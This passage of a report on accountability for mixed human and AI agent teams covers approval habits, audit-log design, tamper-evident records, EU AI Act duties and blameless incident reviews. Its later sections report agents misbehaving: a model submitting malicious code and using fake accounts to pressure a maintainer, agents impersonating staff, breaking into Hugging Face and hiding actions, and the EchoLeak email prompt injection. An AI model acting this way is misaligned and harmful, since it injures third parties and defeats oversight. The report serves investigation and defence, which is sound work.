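Developers' own accounts also suggest limited attention. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so developers seem to pay more attention when the risk is higher, at least to some extent.

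Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

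Developers who inspected the exact list of changes, however, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without much scrutiny, such as changing the settings of live systems. The survey can't establish cause and effect, but people may find it easier to check something concrete than to answer a general request for permission.

The number of approvals is also a poor measure of supervision. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Research that Wu and colleagues cite found that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and occasionally steps in may be supervising better than someone who approves every action by hand.

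### Should one person own the result?

Instead of relying on many small approvals, an organization can name one person who owns the system or process for as long as it runs. BSI (2026), the British standards body, argues that AI governance requires "a clear owner". This is attractive for temporary teams because the owner is still there after the team breaks up. Customers and investigators then know whom to ask, and nobody can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

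In *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, the consultancy McKinsey proposes that one person answer for the platform and another for the workflow that uses it. McKinsey argues that if a company doesn't make both duties explicit, nobody will know who should apply the lessons of a failure.

The main objection is that naming an owner may just move the blame to someone without control. An owner who can't change an agent's permissions, delay a release or pay for more tests is still in Elish's crumple zone. Drawing on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, Smith (2026) concludes in *Who should own AI?* that naming an owner matters less than deciding who has the authority to make everyday decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* goes further, describing the search for a single culprit as a model that is breaking down. It recommends working out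 fully how a failure happened and spreading ownership across teams.

Neither side has much direct evidence. BSI and McKinsey both sell services in this area. Smith's survey describes how companies already share accountability for complex decisions, so it can't show whether a single owner leads to fewer failures or better repairs.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the owner has to answer for a failure but not take all the blame for it. One person can be responsible for finding out what happened, telling customers and getting the fault fixed, while an inquiry traces the causes to other people. Spreading that duty across several teams seems riskier, because a customer who has lost money needs someone who can't refer her to another team. A single owner is therefore the better default, if that person can stop the system and has the budget to repair it. A company that won't give the owner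 that authority and budget should name someone more senior.

### What the on-call engineer signed for

In the double-refund case, the engineer's signature shows that the engineer released the refund rule and held the role that allowed it, so the engineer owes an explanation of that decision. The signature doesn't show that the engineer had checked the code, because the contractor had already reviewed it and the release process may have required only proof of that review. The engineer also didn't knowingly accept the risk of paying customers twice, since nobody had noticed it.

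Information was probably the weakest of the four conditions. Both retries were in the finished code, but nothing suggests that the approval screen showed them together. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% struggled to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

An investigator would have to ask about the other conditions. Someone who handles releases may know little about payments. The engineer had just come on shift and may have had other work waiting. The right to refuse may also have been hard to use if the manager had promised the new rule for that evening.

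The answers could change the judgement a good deal. Missing the fault would look like the engineer's failure if the engineer understood payments, had an hour to spare, could have postponed the release and had a summary that listed both retries. But if the engineer had five minutes and a note that the review was complete, most of the blame would belong to whoever designed the release process, though the contractor might deserve some too.

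The engineer's colleagues may be less forgiving. They can easily see that refusing the release would have prevented all 400 double refunds, and work by Nyilasy et al. suggests that people assign more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI system. An investigator should try to judge the decision by what the engineer could have known that day.

The company could also ask for clearer sign-offs next time. The manager would accept the risk of changing how refunds work, and the contractor would list what the review had tested. The on-call engineer would confirm only that the release was in order, and a permanent owner of the payment system would answer for the result. This takes longer than one click, so the company should probably reserve it for changes that move money or are hard to reverse.

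## What must a record show to connect an action to a person?

The engineer's approval is only one entry in the history of the double refunds. To trace a payment on a customer's bank statement back to the people behind it, an investigator needs an entry for every step in between, and each entry must identify the step that led to it. A company can keep many logs and still be unable to do this if the logs don't show how the steps connect or if several people and agents share one account.

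### One refund, step by step

Suppose a support worker asks an AI orchestrator agent to refund a customer €80, and the orchestrator starts a sub-agent to handle the payment.

| Step | Parent | What happens | What the entry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The support worker asks for the refund | Her own account, the exact request, the time |
| 2 | 1 | The orchestrator starts a payment sub-agent | Its instance ID, model version, prompt, settings and permissions; the full message it sent |
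| 3 | 2 | The sub-agent asks to pay €80 | The same details for the sub-agent; the tool, the amount, and whose authority it used |
| 4 | 3 | A supervisor approves the payment | Her account, what the screen showed her, her answer, the time |
| 5 | 3 | The payment service sends the money | The order, the amount, the confirmation or error, any further attempt |

The first two columns come from distributed tracing, a method engineers use to follow one request through many programs. All the entries for a request carry the same trace ID. Each entry also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that started it. An investigator can follow the parent IDs from the payment in step 5 to step 3, then 2, then 1, and reach the support worker. The approval has the same parent as the payment, so the investigator can find it along the way. If the entry for step 2 is missing, the trail stops at a sub-agent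 that closed long ago.

Timestamps alone are not enough to connect an action to a person, because an orchestrator may handle fifty refunds at once and the log will mix their entries together. Names are not enough either, since a later agent can take an earlier one's name.

The record has to give the exact model version, because a name ending in "latest" may refer to a different model next month. It also has to include prompts and settings, because Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 altered the results without a new model. Failures should be recorded too, because a missing confirmation sets off a retry. The software that runs the agents should record all this as it happens, rather than rely on an agent's summary afterwards.

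The authority field in a record is easy to get wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who asks, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. Suppose the support worker may refund up to €100, but the sub-agent's credentials allow €1,000. If the sub-agent refunds €600, the payment service accepts the credentials and pays. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own power on behalf of someone who lacks it. A log that contains only the credentials makes the payment look authorised, so the investigator also needs the worker's limit to see that it wasn't.

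### Shared logins

A record can connect an action to a person only if each person and each agent instance has a separate identity. Suppose an orchestrator, two sub-agents and three employees all log in to the payment service as "refunds". The log will correctly show that "refunds" paid €600, but the investigator will have six candidates. More detailed logging at the payment service won't help, because the service never received information about which of the six was using the account. If an agent works through an employee's personal account, the log will show that employee's name, even if they weren't working at the time.

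The Cloud Security Alliance, a cybersecurity association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). It found that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for AI agents and 31% let agents run under human users' identities. About 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

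The remedy is to give each instance its own credentials, which name the person it is working for and expire when the run ends. About half the organisations (52%) already use "workload identities", which belong to a program instead of a person. An investigator can use these to identify which program acted, but not necessarily which run of it or who requested the action.

In an earlier survey that asked more directly about tracing, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments, and another 46% could do so in some environments. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and co-wrote its questions. On its website, Strata describes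 the 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor". That is a stronger claim, because the survey also counted traces that ended at another program, so the share that could name a person may be lower.

A third vendor's survey gives a similar figure for a different question. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs asked 300 business leaders in February 2026 whether they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Only 26% were very confident that they could.

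The surveys suggest that reliable tracing was still uncommon, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Each sponsor sells something that would help with the problem it measured, and respondents gave opinions about their own systems, which nobody tested.

### Measuring whether a record is good enough

Companies could test their records instead of relying on opinion. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions an auditor should be able to answer from the record, with measures for each.

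| Question | What they measure | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of needed fields in each entry | It lists a database query but not what the query asked for |
| In what context? | The share of the work's phases that the log covers, and how much is missing | It includes an email but not the earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
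| Did the action follow the rules? | The share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness and chain depth | It names a sub-agent but not who gave it the work |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | A level of integrity from 0 to 3, and the time it takes to verify the record | Someone could have changed an entry unnoticed |

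The third question has three possible answers: the action followed the rule, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if the log's format omits a field needed to check the rule, nobody can ever tell, however many entries the log has. For example, if a company forbids refunding customers more than they paid, but its payment log doesn't include the original price, an auditor can't check any refund against that rule.

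Gaps in the context are also hard to interpret. If a log contains no tests, the sub-agent may have run none, or it may have run some that the software did not record. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might settle this, though Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves the whole chain, from whoever or whatever acted back to the original requester. If an agent team takes ten relevant actions and seven have a full chain, then

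attribution completeness = 7 / 10 = 0.7

Chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover per action, counting back from the action until the first gap. Suppose each full chain has three links: sub-agent, orchestrator and support worker. If seven of ten actions have full chains and the other three lead only to a sub-agent, the depth is (7 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 2.4. An entry that names the sub-agent and the worker but not the orchestrator counts as only one link, because nothing connects the sub-agent to the worker.

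A score of 0.7 can be misleading because the company decides which actions are relevant, so it can raise its score by leaving awkward ones off the list. The measure also gives every action the same weight, even though the three broken chains might be the ones that moved money. Nian and colleagues don't suggest what score is good enough.

### What SARC records

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, takes a different approach and specifies what the software must write. SARC is a design for checking rules while agents run, and every action in its log carries six items:

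- the chain of people and agents that led to the action
- the agent that planned it
- the agent that carried it out
- the tool it used
- the authority it had
- the rules the software checked, with the results

The authority for an action is limited to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares, so handing work to a more powerful agent can't increase it. In the €600 example, the worker's €100 limit would also apply to the sub-agent, so the payment would be blocked and the log would record the reason.

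Besanson also describes "attribution dilution", in which every action has a recorded author but, after many handoffs, its relation to the original request is no longer clear. SARC therefore keeps the log as a tree, with each sub-agent's full entries under the step that started it. An orchestrator that stores only "the payment agent issued the refund" loses the evidence of who decided what.

The six items don't include the model version, the prompt or the result. The rest of each SARC entry stores the situation before and after the action, but a company would have to add the model version and prompt. Besanson tested the design on simulated purchasing, where it prevented forbidden actions. That test doesn't show whether the design would help investigators trace responsibility.

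SARC's check for attribution is also weaker than attribution completeness. It requires a non-empty chain and some authority that the whole chain shares, so a chain with the orchestrator missing could pass. An auditor could catch the gap by testing for attribution completeness, but only if they already knew the true chain, which auditors rarely do after an accident. A company can instead run a rehearsal, giving its agents a task with a known chain and checking whether the log reproduces it.

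### How to detect an altered entry

After a loss, the company that holds the logs often has money at stake in what they show. The other parties will want to know that nobody has edited them. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change the record without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects what each one says.
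- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a one-letter change almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and the program calculates the new fingerprint from that and the new entry's text. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

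| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Contractor completes review | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:40 Engineer approves release | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 14:41 Release goes live | b93a | 2f60 |

Suppose someone changes "Engineer" to "Manager" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets, say, 51d8, which does not match the recorded b93a. The forger can replace b93a with 51d8, but entry 3 still contains b93a, so the two entries no longer match. If the forger corrects entry 3 as well, its fingerprint changes from 2f60 to something else.

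A forger who controls the whole log can therefore rebuild the chain from entry 2 onwards, and it will look intact. To catch this, someone outside the forger's reach needs a copy of the last fingerprint. The company could send each day's last fingerprint to the consultancy or the AI vendor without revealing anything in the log. A digital signature also helps, because the forger would need the secret signing key, but it won't stop an insider who has that key.

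Neither method makes an entry true. If the engineer's colleague approved the release from the engineer's unlocked computer, the chain will protect an entry that names the wrong person. Signing an old log also cannot show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

### What good records cost, and what survives without them

Nian and colleagues measured how much logging slows agents down, using Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice, since a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

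This is good evidence that tamper-evident logging doesn't have to be slow. Aegis records what made the call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation. In the €80 refund, it would document the sub-agent's payment request well but might not lead back to the support worker. Getting the whole chain from agents that run on different companies' software is still an unsolved problem. The 8.3-millisecond figure also doesn't account for the cost of storing the logs or paying people to read them.

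Nian and colleagues describe a method for cases where the logs are gone. Implicit execution tracing slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can use it to estimate which agent wrote which part of a finished text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its score for identifying agents fell to 22–24%. Other methods scored 0–4% on that test, but 22–24% is still far too unreliable to decide who pays for a loss.

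The method also works only if someone set it up before the agents ran. It can suggest which agent wrote a passage, but not who asked for it or whether anyone approved it. It would probably help little in the refund case, since a retry may be only a few lines of code.

Their third set of results comes from an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems and rated 44% of them critical. These results support only the narrow point that software with weak security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, because the scan did not examine the quality of the projects' logs.

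Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, as they acknowledge, and have not yet fully audited a working system. They studied only open-source projects, and large companies' private systems may have better or worse records.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, but says little about what the logs should contain. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems once they are in use.

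The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which include some kinds of face recognition. Their logs must cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. A provider might therefore comply without storing a parent ID or an exact prompt.

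Businesses that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from BAUER GROUP. Providers must keep the logs under their control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

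| Type of high-risk system | Duties now start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed obligations. The amending law, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lets the European Commission limit some duties, including logging, for products whose own safety rules offer at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

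An agent that writes refund code is probably not high-risk, so its owner can decide what to log and how long to keep the logs, subject to other laws and any contracts.

### What a complete log leaves out

Even a perfect log would leave questions about why people and agents acted as they did. It can include an agent's explanation for a step, but that explanation may not reflect what produced the step. People's comments may also leave out reasons, as when a reviewer types only "looks fine." *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. With the same model and inputs, an investigator may reproduce what a system did. To judge whether the decision was appropriate, she also needs to know whether the right information was available and whether the model was suitable for the job.

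Attention is just as hard to establish. By the same paper's own account, its proposed records can't distinguish a reviewer who seriously reconsidered a decision from one who went through the motions. Timing helps a little, mainly by showing when a reviewer didn't pay attention. If the engineer approved 600 lines of code four seconds after opening them, the engineer did not read them, but a screen left open for forty minutes doesn't show whether the engineer read every line or was away from the desk.

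A log also can't show whether a person was free to refuse. A run of two hundred approvals looks the same whether the work was good or the last person to refuse lost her job. An investigator would have to check the release policy and the manager's messages, and interview the people involved. The approval screen could record some of this at the time by offering a third choice, such as "I haven't had enough time to check", but it would miss anyone who was afraid to choose it.

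Recording more can conflict with privacy, so it is not always the solution. Eye-tracking or constant screen capture might reveal something about attention, but employees would reasonably object. Prompts and payment logs often contain customers' personal data, and EU privacy law requires companies to limit how much of it they keep. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't resolve it.

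### The record the refund case needed

In the double-refund case, the agents wrote the code, and the company's ordinary payment software then made the refunds. The agents had closed before anyone discovered the harm. The company needed logs of both the agents' work and the payments, linked by the release number, because neither log alone would cover both the code and the refunds.

| Entry | What it should contain | What it would help to settle |
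|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's account, the exact wording and any deadline | What the manager asked for, and how much time the team had |
| Division of the work | The orchestrator's instance ID, model version, prompt, settings and permissions; its full message to each sub-agent | Whether either sub-agent knew about the other's retry |
| Each retry | The sub-agent's instance ID, parent ID, model version, prompt and permissions; the lines it wrote; the tests it ran | Which instance wrote which fault, and what it had tested |
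| Review | The contractor's account and employer, who gave the instructions, the code version, what the review covered | Whether the contractor was careless, and which company directed the review |
| Sign-off | The engineer's account, the start of the shift, the handover note, the code version, what the screen showed, what the approval meant | What the engineer could have known |
| Release | The release number, the code version, the time, the account that released it | Whether the company released the same code that people had checked |
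| Each payment | The order, the price paid, the amount, the release number, which retry sent it, any confirmation | Which customers received too much, and through which fault |

With these entries, the finance department could start from one customer who received €120 twice. The second payment's entry would identify the retry that sent it and the release it belonged to. From the release, the department could trace the code version, then the sub-agent, the orchestrator and the manager. Both sub-agents' entries would have the same parent, so an investigator could compare the orchestrator's two messages. The exact model version would also matter, because the vendor updated the model in week two, and a test on the new model would be weak evidence of how the old one behaved.

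These records would not help if the company deleted them too soon, as it would have done with a 30-day retention setting. Six months would have been long enough here, though a lawsuit could take years. A sensible compromise is to keep the short entries for as long as someone could bring a claim and delete the full transcripts sooner, unless the work involved payments or something hard to reverse.

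If each payment entry had included the price the customer paid, the record could have helped detect the double refunds as well as investigate them. A simple program could have compared refunds with prices every night, and it would have flagged the first double refund by the next morning. The finance department instead found 400 of them in week six.

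## Should an incident review look for someone to blame?

Once the finance department has found the double refunds, the company needs the contractor and the engineer to explain what they saw and why they let the code through. Logs don't record those reasons, and both people know they could lose their work by answering honestly. How the company treats people who admit mistakes therefore affects how much it can learn.

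Many software companies use a blameless review, which looks for conditions that should change and doesn't punish honest error. Aviation law goes further and separates safety investigations from disputes about who pays. Their experience suggests that a review shouldn't look for someone to blame, as long as a separate process can still deal with recklessness and compensation.

### How a blameless review works

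John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, helped to popularise blameless incident reviews among software engineers with a 2012 article. He described a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for a failure and her colleagues learn to keep quiet about details. Managers then know less about how people work, which makes the next failure more likely. Etsy instead let engineers say, without fear of punishment, what they had done, expected and assumed. Allspaw assumed that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, so the review should find out why.

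Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, described a similar practice in a 2016 book. They decide in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data, so holding one isn't an accusation. A typical review has four steps:

1. **Timeline.** The people involved reconstruct events from logs and memory, including what each person knew at each point.
2. **Contributing conditions.** They ask what made the failure possible and why nobody caught it sooner. There is usually more than one answer.
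3. **Actions with owners.** Each change gets a named person and an entry in the system that tracks unfinished work.
4. **Checking and sharing.** Senior engineers check that the analysis goes deep enough, and other teams get to read it.

"Be more careful next time" isn't a useful action, because nobody can check whether it has happened. "Block refunds above the price paid" is better, if it has an owner and a date. In a blameless review, reviewers can still name people, for example by stating that the on-call engineer approved the release at 14:40, but they treat the approval as something to explain.

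### Where just culture draws the line

Just culture, an approach common in aviation and medicine, tries to separate ordinary error from conduct such as releasing code while knowing that it failed a payment test. EU aviation law protects front-line staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those who commit gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, gave hospitals a more detailed version in 2001.

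| Conduct | Example in a code review | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | She misreads a line | Support her and fix whatever made the slip easy |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut whose danger she doesn't see or thinks is justified | She skips a slow payment test because everyone does | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | She sees a test pay a customer twice and approves the code anyway | Discipline her |

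The size of the loss doesn't affect the response. A misread line gets the same treatment whether it costs €5 or €48,000.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that somebody has to apply these categories and decide whether a shortcut was reckless, usually after a bad outcome has made the danger look obvious. He therefore thinks it matters more who draws the line than where they draw it. If the manager who set the deadline also judges the engineer who skipped a test to meet it, the manager has a reason to call the engineer reckless.

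A stated line is useful despite Dekker's objection, because a company without one will still punish some people, probably less consistently. His objection does support giving the decision to someone outside the chain of command, advised by people who do the same job. Temporary teams have a further problem, because a company can stop using a contractor without deciding anything about her conduct. If only employees were protected, she would still have good reason to say little.

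### How aviation separates learning from liability

In December 1974, a TWA crew descended too early on an unclear approach and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the programme since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA can't use the report to punish the sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension. The violation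 must have been inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years.

Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law also prohibits using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In practice, courts exclude the Board's conclusions about probable cause but often admit the facts its investigators collected. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove fault with those facts and their own experts.

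A company's review of an AI incident has no comparable protection. The other side in a lawsuit can often demand a copy unless the review is covered by legal privilege, as some of Workday's bias tests were. US federal courts don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but it's less clear that this rule covers the written analysis behind the repair. A company's lawyers may therefore want engineers to write down as little as possible.

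### Does protection produce more reports?

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001, a new law made their reports confidential and protected them from penalties. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

Controllers can't have become 65 times more careless, so they must have been reporting more of what happened. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase. The figures don't show whether accidents became rarer.

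Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly recorded more medication errors, probably because staff felt able to discuss them. The study was small and didn't test the effect of changing staff's protection from blame, but it is a good reason not to assume that the team with the most reported incidents is the worst. MIT Sloan Management Review makes a stronger claim, that blame-free review panels at airlines such as Air France and KLM have made flying safer, but it gives no figures.

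### Who escapes when nobody is blamed?

The main objection to reviews that avoid blame is that they can attribute a failure to "the process" and spare whoever designed it. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review favours shared accounts over blame but accepts that leaders can use such accounts to obscure accountability. In 2024, Google traced its Gemini tool's historically inaccurate images to flawed tuning. The article suggests that a fuller review might also have considered the pressure to release quickly and incentives that discouraged cautious testing.

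Looking for someone to blame doesn't reliably lead to the decision-makers either. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. The official investigation had also documented problems with design decisions, safety culture and regulation, but these had less effect on the public and judicial response. Boeing removed its chief executive after two crashes killed 346 people, but its quality failures continued, and a door plug blew off one of its aircraft in 2024. These examples were chosen to support the article's case, so they can't show which approach works better overall. But the Boeing example does show that a company can punish someone senior and still not fix its problems.

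Blameless reviews can answer much of the objection by describing managers' decisions in as much detail as engineers' actions. "Schedule pressure" is too vague. If the review instead records that the head of product moved the release forward two weeks and cancelled the payment test, that person can explain the decision, but they shouldn't run the review.

### What changes with AI agents

An agent instance has no career to protect, so a promise not to punish it won't make its account more honest. AI Investigations, an open guide for investigators, treats a model's answers as "artifacts, not testimony". It also recommends treating rerun results as rates. If 6 of 20 reruns produce the faulty retry, the investigator learns that the fault is fairly common under those conditions, but not why it occurred the first time.

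The companies that develop and deploy the agent have customers and reputations to protect. An AI vendor may withhold details of a model's training for fear of blame, just as a nurse might hide a medication error. If the vendor holds the evidence, a blameless culture inside the deploying company won't help reviewers get it.

An engineer who makes a mistake takes the lesson to her next team, but an AI instance retains nothing after it closes. The next team benefits only if someone changes the agent's instructions, permissions, tools or model. The deployer usually controls the first three, and the vendor controls the model. Permissions are normally more dependable than instructions, which an agent can misread or ignore. One advantage of software is that a single change can reach every later instance at once, though a bad change spreads just as fast.

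The right change depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that an agent may do something harmful for an innocent reason. A simple filter on its commands may be enough in that case, but a model deliberately evading its restrictions will get around the filter.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had to consider both its test setup and the model after an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI improved its test environment and monitoring, and investigated why the model had behaved that way. Anthropic also analysed the model. AISI's improvements were necessary whatever caused the behaviour, but they would not help another organisation that ran the same model without them.

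An incident review still needs to examine the human side of the team. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case from October 2026 in which the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. In its review, Trajectory noted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which a review of only the agents' behaviour would have missed.

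### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups and lists the information needed to test each one. The examples below apply this framework to the double-refund case and are only possibilities.

| Factors | What they include | Possible example | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | Every sub-agent has a standing instruction to handle failed requests itself | System documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
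| Contextual | How someone defined the task, and the tools and information available | The orchestrator told neither sub-agent about the other's work | User prompts, outside information, tool versions, settings and errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | A sub-agent didn't check whether anything else would resend the payment | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

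"Cognitive" describes visible errors in what an agent does and doesn't imply a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups of factors. So an investigator who finds that a sub-agent overlooked something should then ask why, as they would in a blameless review of a person's mistake.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual cause was fairly clear, because Copilot could read an inbox that contained the email. The scaffolding had also failed to block the attack. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a real request or had recognised the attack and complied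 anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect what produced the response.

The framework's creators argue that developers should therefore keep complete logs for a standard period and extend it when an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions. They have not tested whether the framework helps investigators find causes more reliably.

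Ezell and colleagues' framework also concentrates on the agent. Its three groups have no obvious place for a rushed human reviewer or a manager's deadline. An aviation scheme they cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, and a company with a mixed team should add both.

### Who should investigate?

Companies investigate most of their own AI incidents. Fortune (2026) published the objection that AI developers evaluate their own safety, decide which failures matter and choose what the public learns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed an alternative on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

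The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal under which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would then ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

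A full investigation requires much more access than outsiders usually get. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also test how the models behave when trained without parts of that data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

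METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May 2026 documented 44 incidents, across several major developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had tried to hide what they had done. METR has an interest in the proposal because it has raised money partly to investigate AI incidents, but that doesn't weaken its argument that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model.

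OpenAI agreed to an assessment by METR. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that outsiders could examine the incident only with OpenAI's consent. They want a US federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Such a body would be more like aviation's investigators, and companies would probably ask for similar limits on the use of its conclusions in court.

Some politicians care more about liability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley's rule for AI developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." Aviation's experience suggests the US could have both liability and reviews that don't assign blame, if investigators published the facts and left the courts to decide who pays.

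### What the EU requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents, and only one currently has much effect.

| | Most powerful general-purpose models | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 55 | Article 73 |
| Who reports | The provider of a model with "systemic risk" | The provider of the system |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
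| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Normally 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In practice, waiting for the high-risk rules to start |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that the postponed high-risk rules will not start until December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on Article 73, predates the delay and still gives August 2026. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the harms covered include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

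The AI Office can already enforce the duty for general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's powers began on 2 August 2026 and that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

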